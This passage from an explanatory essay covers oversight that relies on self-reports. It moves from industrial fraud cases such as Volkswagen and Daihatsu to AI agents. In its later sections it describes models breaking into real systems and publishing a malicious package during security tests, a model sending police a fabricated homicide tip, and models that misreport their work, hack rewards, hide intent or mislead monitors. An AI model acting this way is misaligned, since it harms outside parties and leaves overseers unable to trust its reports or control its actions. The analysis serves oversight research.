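3. Who can change the main reading, and what else can they change? The engineer removes everything those people can reach from the list of possible checks.
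4. Which of the remaining measurements reveals a dangerous error in time? The scale does, for both the frozen reading and the drift.
5. How often will the check raise a false alarm, and who will respond? If nobody is on duty at night, an alarm that needs a person won't help then.
6. What should the controller do until someone knows the true state?

The last question needs an answer before an alarm occurs. Some processes can be stopped, but the tank can't, because it runs dry with the pump off and overflows with it on. Its controller could ignore the level reading and run the pump on a fixed timer, eight minutes on and eight minutes off. The water would then rise and fall by 0.4 m each cycle and return to its starting level, whatever that was. A 2% error in the inflow would shift the level by about 6 cm an hour, so if it started in the normal range, the operator would have hours to measure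 it with a dipstick.

This works only if the drain is open. If someone has closed it, each run of the pump adds 0.8 m, and a tank that started at 1.0 m reaches the float switch in the second run. The operator should check the drain as well as the level. If the level was very high or low when the alarm sounded, the first run or pause could take it past a limit, so the operator should read the scale before deciding whether to run or pause the pump first. Before returning to automatic control, the operator should compare the gauge with the dipstick at least twice, several minutes apart, because a frozen or replayed reading can be right once by chance.

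A forger may also set off the alarm on purpose. If every alarm shuts down a factory, anyone who can disturb one sensor can stop production, and after a few false alarms the managers may disconnect the check, much as the pilots in the simulator switched off their warnings. Running the tank by the clock takes little more effort than walking over to check the level with a dipstick, so the operator can do it after every alarm.

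## Companies that falsify their own safety and quality data

Regulators seldom have a measurement as independent as the scale under the tank. A regulator is a controller whose commands are permits, certificates, fines and shutdown orders, and most of its feedback consists of documents that companies write about themselves. (Developers of AI systems report on their own safety in the same way.)

Falsifying a sensor usually takes an intruder or a dishonest technician, but a company that falsifies its own reports already has access to every instrument. It also knows what result the regulator expects and usually understands the process better than the regulator does. Signatures don't protect against this, because the company signs the reports it falsifies. The typical unsafe control action is to certify a product that breaks the limits. But people within the company may disagree, and some may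 tell the regulator the truth.

### Volkswagen: software that detected the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. The manufacturer submits results from emissions tests, in which the car follows a published pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still.

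In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen accepted a statement of facts as true. According to that statement, supervisors realised in 2006 that their engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. The engineers instead wrote software that recognised the pattern of the test. The emission controls worked fully on the test rollers, and the car met the limits, but the software reduced their effect on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

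Volkswagen's cars emitted cleaner exhaust during laboratory tests than on the road. The laboratory's instruments could therefore be accurate, and recalibrating them, encrypting the results or repeating the same test would not have revealed the deception. Regulators believed that the cars complied, and Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of them between 2009 and 2015.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. They tested three cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, and the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

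The road tests showed that emissions were too high but not why. CARB asked Volkswagen for the reason, so the inquiry again depended on the company's own account. For 17 months, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered supposed repairs. One software update, which they described as an improvement, also used the steering wheel's angle to detect the test more reliably, since the wheel is not turned during a test on rollers. In March 2015, employees of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi told CARB that their larger engines did not have the problem. CARB approved the new models the next day, although those engines had a similar device.

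The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored instructions from supervisors and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road.

Volkswagen had commercial reasons for the deception. Selling diesel cars in America was an important strategic goal, and in the larger cars the deception allowed a smaller tank for exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left more luggage space. Engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. About 40 employees later deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company recovered. The statement is strong evidence of what these employees did, but it doesn't establish what the management board knew, because the supervisors it describes all ranked below the board. The company agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal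 penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

### BNFL: measurements copied from earlier records

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made fuel pellets from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides at Sellafield for reactors in Japan. An automatic system measured the diameter of every pellet and rejected those outside the limits. As Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time, workers then remeasured a small sample by hand. In 1999, BNFL discovered that workers had falsified some of these manual results by using spreadsheets to copy figures from earlier batches.

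Copying old figures was a form of replay, done on paper. The figures were genuine measurements of other pellets, so their average and spread were normal, and only the repetition could reveal the copying. Suppose someone notes the level of the water tank at ten random moments each week, to the nearest centimetre. The level has about 40 possible values, so the chance that two weeks of genuine readings match in all ten places is one in 40¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand trillion. Comparing each list with the earlier ones would therefore reveal an exact copy at once, but not one in which the worker had changed every figure slightly.

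BNFL reported the falsification to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which began investigating in September 1999, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL meets safety targets*. Until then, the customer and the regulator had reason to believe that a manual check had confirmed the automatic one. According to early reports, none of the fuel then on its way to Japan was affected, but the energy minister later confirmed in Parliament that four affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard, 2000).

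The inspectors blamed a "systematic management failure" but could not establish a motive. Nuclear Engineering International quotes them as naming the tedium of the job, the poor layout of the plant and the ease of manipulating the computer records as contributing factors. BNFL's privatisation plans depended on its Japanese contracts, according to edie's *High level resignations expected following damning report on Sellafield's safety infractions*, but that is weak evidence of the workers' motives, since they may have only wanted to avoid a dull task.

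The inspectors judged the fuel safe because the automatic system had already measured every pellet. However, the second check no longer provided any evidence that this system worked. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* describes some of the pellets as being of "unknown mass and quality", which overstates the problem, at least for the diameter.

### Clark and Wilson's rule

A search for repeated figures only compares records with other records. David Clark and David Wilson explained the limits of this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which drew on accounting practice. Records are internally consistent if they agree with one another, and externally consistent if they match the objects they describe. A computer can check internal consistency, but it usually has no sensor for checking external consistency, so somebody has to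 count the goods in the warehouse.

Nobody can count everything every day, so between counts Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duties. One person orders the goods, another records their arrival, a third records the invoice and a fourth pays. If one of them invents a delivery, the others' records won't match unless these people conspire. Assigning people to the tasks at random makes conspiracy harder.

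An external check at BNFL would have meant remeasuring pellets from the batch. For Volkswagen, it meant measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Such a check can still fail if the company chooses which items the inspector tests.

### Daihatsu: parts that were not in the cars on sale

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, submitted false safety test results over more than three decades. In 2023, an independent committee found 174 irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The oldest case dated from 1989, but Fortune (2023) reported that the number of cases rose from 2014.

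Some Daihatsu employees falsified test reports. ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments* mentions false headrest test results and false test speeds. Others altered the cars being tested. For airbag tests on several models, they used a different electronic control unit from the one in the cars on sale. Even an accurate report of such a test would mislead the authorities, who believed they were approving the production model. Inspectors can prevent this by picking a car from the factory's output or buying one from a dealer.

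A whistleblower's report exposed falsified crash tests at Daihatsu. In April 2023 the company admitted falsifying tests for four models, about 88,000 vehicles, as Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023) reported. By December the number of models had risen to 64. As at BNFL, the company's first disclosure covered only a fraction of the problem.

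The committee blamed an "excessively tight and rigid development schedule" and managers who lacked expertise. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, said employees were under intense pressure to pass crash tests at the first attempt, because every further attempt destroyed another car. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* quotes him summarising the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven". Toyota regretted that the models it had ordered might have added to the burden, though Kaiami did not hold Toyota responsible.

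When Daihatsu tested the cars again, nearly all of them met the standards. The one possible exception was a model, sold under two names, whose doors might not unlock after a side collision. The false reports were therefore mostly for tests that the cars would have passed, but nobody could know that until someone repeated the tests.

Similarly, Kobe Steel admitted in 2017 that it had falsified quality certificates for metal sold to hundreds of customers, in some cases for decades. The controllers it misled were mainly manufacturers, who use such certificates to decide whether a metal is strong enough for a car or an aircraft.

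### Hamaoka: a false account of genuine calculations

External checks are harder when the data describe a hypothetical earthquake. Before the Japanese utility Chubu Electric could restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, which has been shut since 2011, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the site could experience. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reports that the company told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2019 that it would run 20 simulations under different conditions and use the one closest to their average. TerraDaily reported that in September 2023 the NRA approved the company's estimate of 1,200 gal, an acceleration of 12 metres per second squared, which is a little more than gravity.

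The company had in fact used two other methods. Before 2018, it produced many sets of 20 simulations and submitted the set it preferred. Later, it chose one simulation and then picked 19 others so that the first appeared closest to the average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a contractor selected favourable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

An invented example shows how much further the second method can lower the average. Suppose one number describes the strength of each simulated earthquake, and 1,000 simulations are normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An honestly chosen set of 20 averages about 100, give or take 2. Someone who divides the 1,000 into 50 sets and submits the one with the lowest average gets about 95. Someone who picks the 20 lowest simulations gets about 76, and one of those 20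 will be close to that average, as the procedure requires.

All 20 simulations in the submitted set could be correct, so an expert at the NRA could check every one without finding an error. The company's account of how it had chosen them was false. To check that account, the regulator would need a record of every simulation, including those the contractor discarded. The regulator could also choose the simulation conditions itself before the company ran anything.

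The NRA learned of the deception in February 2025 from a whistleblower, who used a reporting system set up under the nuclear reactor law. It began questioning the company in May, and the company confirmed the fraud in December. The NRA usually publishes its dealings with utilities but kept this case quiet, partly to protect the whistleblower, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*.

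A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices such as false explanations and concealment, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible because the review was taking so long, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation, but both resigned.

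Chubu Electric decided to withdraw its applications but intends to apply again. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) covers the planned reforms the company presented in late November.

People inside the companies helped expose all four cases. This doesn't mean insiders expose most falsification, because cases in which everyone stays silent rarely become known.

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

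Governments often try to prevent falsification by requiring an outside auditor, but the company usually chooses and pays that auditor. Highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits under this arrangement since 1996. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them entered the new system, and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

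1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than the measurements should have cost.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later.
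4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping all the checks.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the old system. The table combines the published estimates for all pollutants.

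| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Repeat measurements within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, or false compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system thus removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

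The invented readings also clustered just below the legal limit. In the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for particles in boiler exhaust lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. A regulator can look for such clusters without visiting the plant. They are only a reason to investigate, since an honest plant may also aim to stay just below the limit.

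About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall difference in pollution, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

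The trial is much stronger evidence than the company scandals because the plants that changed systems were chosen at random. It can't show which of the four parts of the new system mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat visits, and without those visits, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The results also depend on the colleges having measured honestly, and they come from two regions where most of the plants made textiles.

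Officials at the regulator considered the old audits so unreliable that they gave most of them only a formal review. The effect was closer to a loss of view than to deception, because the officials also ignored the audits that were true.

### When self-reporting can work

Regulators have good reasons to use companies' own reports. Gujarat's pollution board oversees about 20,000 plants, and auditing all of them at 45,000 rupees each would cost 900 million rupees a year, or about $18 million. Companies also have expertise and continuous access that inspectors lack. BNFL's staff could compare one day's measurements with the previous day's, while an inspector who came twice a year might never have seen both sets. A company can also disclose a problem that outsiders would not have found, as BNFL did.

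Whether disclosure pays depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose the fine for concealing an overflow of the water tank is $100,000. If inspectors find one concealed overflow in ten, the expected fine for concealment is $10,000, so an owner who thinks only of money will report an overflow only if the fine for a reported one is lower than that. If inspectors find half of them, the same owner will report as long as that fine is below $50,000. Independent checks therefore catch false reports and also give owners more reason to report honestly.

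The trial is direct evidence for combining independent pay, random assignment and repeat measurement. The other conditions in the table are inferences from single cases.

| Condition | Where it was missing | What it would mean for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside can measure the object itself | Volkswagen, before the road tests | The inspector brings a dipstick |
| The company can't predict or recognise the check, or choose the object | Volkswagen, Daihatsu | The inspector arrives unannounced and picks the tank |
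| The checker's income doesn't depend on a favourable result | Gujarat's old system | The regulator assigns and pays the inspector |
| The company keeps all its results, including those it rejects | Hamaoka | The owner hands over every reading, not a selection |
| Employees can admit a failure or a delay | Daihatsu, Hamaoka | The operator can report an overflow without losing their job |
| Employees can go past their managers | Chubu Electric's internal warnings | The technician can call the regulator directly |

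Leniency for companies that disclose a problem also needs a limit. The first accounts of the falsification at BNFL and Daihatsu both greatly understated its extent, either because the companies were hiding something or because they had not looked hard enough. A regulator can reduce the penalty for what a company has disclosed and keep the full penalty for anything inspectors find later. This gives the company a reason to search its records thoroughly before it reports.

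## Judging AI oversight that relies on the system's own reports

Employees eventually exposed much of what Volkswagen, Daihatsu and Chubu Electric had hidden, but an AI agent has no employees who could do the same. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands on a computer, and it usually also writes the account of its own work. Its overseers may have ten minutes to judge ten hours of work, so they depend heavily on that account.

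In the control loop, the overseer is the controller and the agent is the controlled process. The overseer can approve a change, correct the agent, alter its permissions or stop it. Typical unsafe control actions are approving a harmful change and stopping the agent too late.

### What the overseer receives

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues describe the feedback at a generic AI company whose coding agent helps write the company's own software. The table sorts the main items by who could change them, which is the question that matters in STPA-Sec.

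| Feedback | Who produces it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the work and reasons for a change | The agent | Yes |
| Reasoning that the agent writes before each action | The agent | Yes |
| Answers to the overseer's questions | The agent | Yes |
| The changed code | The agent | Yes, but anyone can run it and see what it does |
| Results of tests stored with the code | The agent or the developers | Yes, if it can edit the tests |
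| Results of tests that a separate team keeps | That team | Only if it can reach them |
| Log of commands and their results | The platform that runs the agent | Only if it can reach the logging system |
| Risk score | A second model that monitors the agent | Indirectly, because the second model reads what the agent writes |

The summary, the reasoning and the answers are self-reports. The log is the closest to an independent channel, but its independence depends on what the system has permission to change. According to Carlucci and colleagues, internal coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and are technically able to try to modify it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

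The people at the end of the chain see only a small part of this feedback. One model flags suspicious sessions, another filters and summarises them, and a small team reads perhaps a few dozen cases a week. Carlucci and colleagues consider it a hazard when only automated components filter critical feedback before it reaches a person. They would require that people can always access the unfiltered data.

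### How an honest agent can mislead its overseers

Carlucci and colleagues used two methods besides STPA. In STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts search a system's description for control loops with missing parts. In FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they look for ordinary variations that together cause harm even when no part has failed.

STECA needs a description of the whole control structure, which AI companies don't publish. The researchers therefore wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. It contains 21 control relationships, five of which have no publicly documented feedback channel. These five include the authority to use a model internally before a full audit and the authority to pause or restrict a model. Public documents also don't identify who decides whether to pause or restrict a model. The companies may have such people and channels,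 but outsiders can't check.

The STPA analysis found that correct feedback can arrive too late. Monitoring usually starts after the agent has finished a session, and a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after that. In one incident Anthropic investigated, a model took about 1,880 actions in a run that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In a run of that length, a harmful action in the first minute could wait most of a day for review. The safety team would then be right to stop the agent, but the damage would already be done. The code might already be in use, because the monitor's score can arrive after the reviewer has accepted the change.

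The analysis lists 35 general causes of unsafe commands. Nine concern bad feedback, and only one of those is feedback that its source fabricated.

The FRAM analysis showed how a reviewer can fail even when everything arrives on time. The reviewer receives the code and the agent's explanation together. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it, and may never form a separate opinion of the code. The second officer of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake, judging every buoy and light by whether it fitted the map. Carlucci and colleagues stress that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time has this problem. Reading the code before the explanation might help, though they didn't test this.

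Tests can also reflect the agent's own judgement. Suppose the owner of the water tank asks an agent to rewrite the pump's program. The gauge reads in metres, but the agent writes the program as if it read in feet, so the pump is set to start at readings below 2.6 and stop at readings above 3.9. The agent also writes a test that gives the program a reading of 4.0 and checks that the pump stops. The test passes, and the agent truthfully reports that it did. With the water at 1.0 m, the new program starts the pump at once. The tank is full at a reading of 3.0, so the program never stops the pump. Without a float switch, the tank would overflow after 40 minutes.

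Here the summary, the program and the test agree because they all contain the same mistake. In a large codebase, such mistakes can build up over months. The agent uses existing code and tests as a guide for its next task, so its habits gradually become the standard by which people judge its work.

Other safeguards can weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and review more changes with the same number of people. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. Upgrading the model can have the same effect immediately if the company calibrated its monitoring for the previous one.

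None of this involves an agent trying to deceive anyone. FRAM assumes that people and systems do their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Their patterns therefore can't be used to predict how an adversary would behave, although an adversary could use some of them. For example, a false explanation can anchor a reviewer just as a true one can.

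The larger weakness is the evidence, which comes from public documents. The researchers therefore modelled how companies intend the work to happen, and they have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs. They also declined to rank the hazards, because the data needed to do so are inside the companies.

### What models wrote and what they did

Some of those data became public in September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the evaluators gave Claude a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude's own process model was wrong from the start because people had given it faulty feedback.

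In July, Anthropic had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. Its main evidence was that Claude's written reasoning regularly called the internet a simulation. A longer investigation gave the company reasons to doubt this self-report, and by September it thought it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements alone.

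In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described these systems in its reasoning as part of an elaborate exercise.

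The investigators first tested whether the model could recognise a real system. They showed separate copies of the same model the computer responses from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context.

| How the model treated the responses | Share |
|---|---|
| Separate copies judged them signs of a real system | 79% |
| During the incident, its reasoning clearly called them real | 1% |
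| During the incident, its reasoning called them simulated | 72% |
| During the incident, its reasoning ignored the question | 27% |

If these percentages cover the same responses, at least 51% of them were ones that the copies judged real and the original model called simulated. That is a better measure of the mismatch than the contrast between 79% and 1%, since a model that ignores a question has not given a false answer. (The 1% stands for three cases, which implies a total of fewer than 300, so the figures probably don't cover all 1,880 actions.)

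Next, the investigators paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether it might be harming real systems. It acknowledged this in 13% of answers. When they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the share rose to 27%. After the model conceded a small chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

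A third experiment poses the hardest problem for anyone who relies on stated reasoning, because new evidence greatly changed the model's stated belief without changing what it did. The investigators replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the network was real. The share of replies in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its planned route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

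Another model, used for internal research, stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. But when the investigators restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. They also asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 answers it wrote that it would not, but in 210 of those cases it then carried on, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it did. Its answers were useless for predicting whether it would stop, although it did not strictly break a promise, because it had only written what it would do if it were certain.

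These figures come from two incidents the company studied because something had gone wrong, so they are not rates for ordinary use. Language models also graded most of the answers, and staff could not check them all. The company notes that the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

Figures from routine monitoring are far more reassuring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, puts the share of outputs with clearly dishonest behaviour below 0.0002%. But this figure includes only the dishonesty that a monitor detected. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Filters that block dangerous cyber activity would have stopped the incident.

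### The homicide tip

A less serious incident shows that records outside the agent's control help only once someone reads them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in a report on unintended actions during tests and internal use.

Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's account. The instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. One page described a killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

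The police were controllers too, and for them the tip was feedback about a real case. Nobody had checked whether the tip was true, and it did no damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
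| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the Wednesday when the police learned of it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The evidence was in the log on the first day, but for ten weeks the control loop was incomplete because nobody read the log. Reading logs is difficult partly because there are so many of them. To search for more break-ins like those in the security exercises, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude itself reviewed those. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents. That incident dated from January, and the company found it only in August, so its first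 disclosure was incomplete, as at BNFL and Daihatsu.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but mostly because of a spam filter. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

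### Error, training artefact or deception

A model's false statement can be an error or a deception. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines an honest model as one that knows what it knows and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and expresses this faithfully (self-expression). An error is a failure of self-knowledge, while deception is a failure of self-expression in which the model represents one thing internally and writes another that misleads the reader.

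Training can produce reports that fall between honesty and deception. *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a forum post about the July incidents, cites research by the organisation FAR on models trained to cheat at their tasks. After training, the models no longer represented the cheating internally as deception, and some would call it desirable when asked. Such a model may faithfully report a distorted view of what it did. The post suggests, as a guess, that something similar happens in commercial models.

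Experiments provide clearer cases of concealment. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a model that Anthropic trained on real coding tasks in 2025. It learned to cheat on them, then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. According to the article's headline, it hid its intent 70% of the time. Even if that figure is accurate, it describes an experimental model and can't be applied to products.

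| Cause | What an overseer might observe | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The report improves when the evidence is clearer | Better information for the agent |
| Training artefact | The same wrong report whoever asks, with no sign of a different view inside the model | Different training |
| Deception | The report depends on who will read it or what it will lead to | A channel that the agent can't influence |

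Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into any row. Its evaluators caused the initial error. Clearer evidence changed what the model wrote, as one would expect of an error, but the private notes also made a difference, which counts against that explanation. The investigators also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools gave a signal that the surroundings were real. However, the tools can produce made-up content, and the company treats the result as weak. The company found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and no attempt to hide evidence of its actions. The company's term, "biased reasoning", seems about right, but the evidence doesn't settle whether any of it was deception in the strict sense.

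The homicide tip is equally hard to classify. Its content was made up, and a reader would have taken it for a witness's memory. The model may have been completing a plausible example of a form, though that would have made little difference to the police.

An overseer rarely needs to know why a report is false before acting. In every row of the table, the overseer's process model is wrong and stopping the agent is equally urgent. The cause matters afterwards, because more training might fix an artefact but could teach a deceptive model to deceive better.

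### What only the agent can report

Asking agents for reports is still worthwhile because it saves time. An agent can summarise a run of 1,880 actions in a few seconds, whereas a person reviewing them at one minute each would need more than 31 hours.

Reports can also reveal things that a log leaves out. In one of the security exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The log shows the attack, but only the model's reasoning shows that it had recognised the company as real and assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise. That explanation led the investigators to run an experiment in which they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often.

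Questioning a system can also expose bias in its reasoning. The internal research model had concluded, after long deliberation, that it was in a replica of the internet. When the investigators suggested that it had weighed the evidence unfairly, it agreed at least partly in every answer and changed its conclusion in 28% of them. Part of this may be a tendency to agree with the person asking, since the question strongly suggested the answer. But separate copies of the model independently supported the criticism, judging 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real network, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

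Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is reasonable if the other methods serve as a check, as they did here, but not if the company relies on the report alone, as it did in July.

Developers can also train models to be honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. This made the models more likely to disclose hidden objectives when questioned about sabotage tasks, even when the prompt pressured them to conceal those objectives. The result is encouraging because admitting a factual error is much simpler than admitting sabotage, yet the training carried over. However, Li and colleagues had to know the hidden objective to score the answers, so it is harder to tell whether the training works for an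 objective that nobody knows about.

### How far the industrial analogy holds

**Independent channels.** A log that the platform records outside the agent's reach provides an independent check, like the scale under the water tank. It needs the same protection, with separate permissions and separate staff. Like any sensor, it covers only what it measures. The log of the homicide tip would show the text and when it was submitted, but someone would still have to notice that the text was untrue.

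**Physical invariants.** Conservation of volume ties the tank's level to its flows, regardless of what anyone writes in the log. A few similar relations hold for agents' work. For example, if an agent reports running a six-minute set of tests 20 times, it should have used two hours of computing. If the bill shows 30 minutes, it ran the set at most five times. But no such relation connects a description of a change with its safety, or a stated reason with the real one, so an overseer can often prove that the agent did less than it reported but seldom that what it did was harmless.

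**Redundant sensors.** A second model that reads the agent's reasoning is like a second gauge on the same input card. The limits on how many sensors may be false assume that some sensors remain genuine, but a persuasive text might mislead every monitor that reads it. Companies already recognise that a monitor and an agent built on similar models could collude. A monitor that sees only the commands and their results would be more independent, but it would miss whatever the reasoning reveals.

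**Active tests.** Overseers of AI have an advantage over plant engineers because they can rerun an incident with one thing changed. Engineers at Natanz couldn't do that with their centrifuges. The investigators of the Mythos 5 incident repeatedly restarted the model from a chosen action, changed one piece of evidence and compared the results. This method relies on what the model does, so it doesn't require honest answers, but the test must be realistic. When the company rebuilt the whole incident as a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real one.

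Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods in question. This access goes well beyond reading the company's report. But METR is working under an agreement with the company it is investigating, whereas researchers in the Gujarat audit trial assigned the auditors at random. Random repeat checks would transfer easily to AI oversight, since an overseer could redo a small, unpredictable share of the work that agents report as finished.

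The analogy with a tank's gauge fails when it comes to calibration. Recalibrating the gauge leaves the water alone, whereas training a model to write better reports changes the model those reports describe. The change can be for the better, as in the work of Li and colleagues. But a developer can directly reward only what graders see. If graders prefer reports that don't mention broken rules, the model may learn either to follow the rules or to stop reporting when it breaks them, and the reports alone would look the same in both cases.

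The developer therefore needs evidence that is never used in training, such as logs that graders don't use or tasks where the truth is known from another source. Carlucci and colleagues similarly require people to keep evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independent of the system being evaluated. This requirement will be hard to meet at companies where AI agents write much of the code, including the tests.

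The owner can read the agent's summary of the pump program to learn what the agent was trying to do. Before approving the program, the owner should run it on a simulated tank that somebody else wrote, where the confusion of feet and metres would show up within 40 simulated minutes. The float switch should stay at 2.5 m, wired directly to the pump's power supply, with no connection to any computer that the agent can use.
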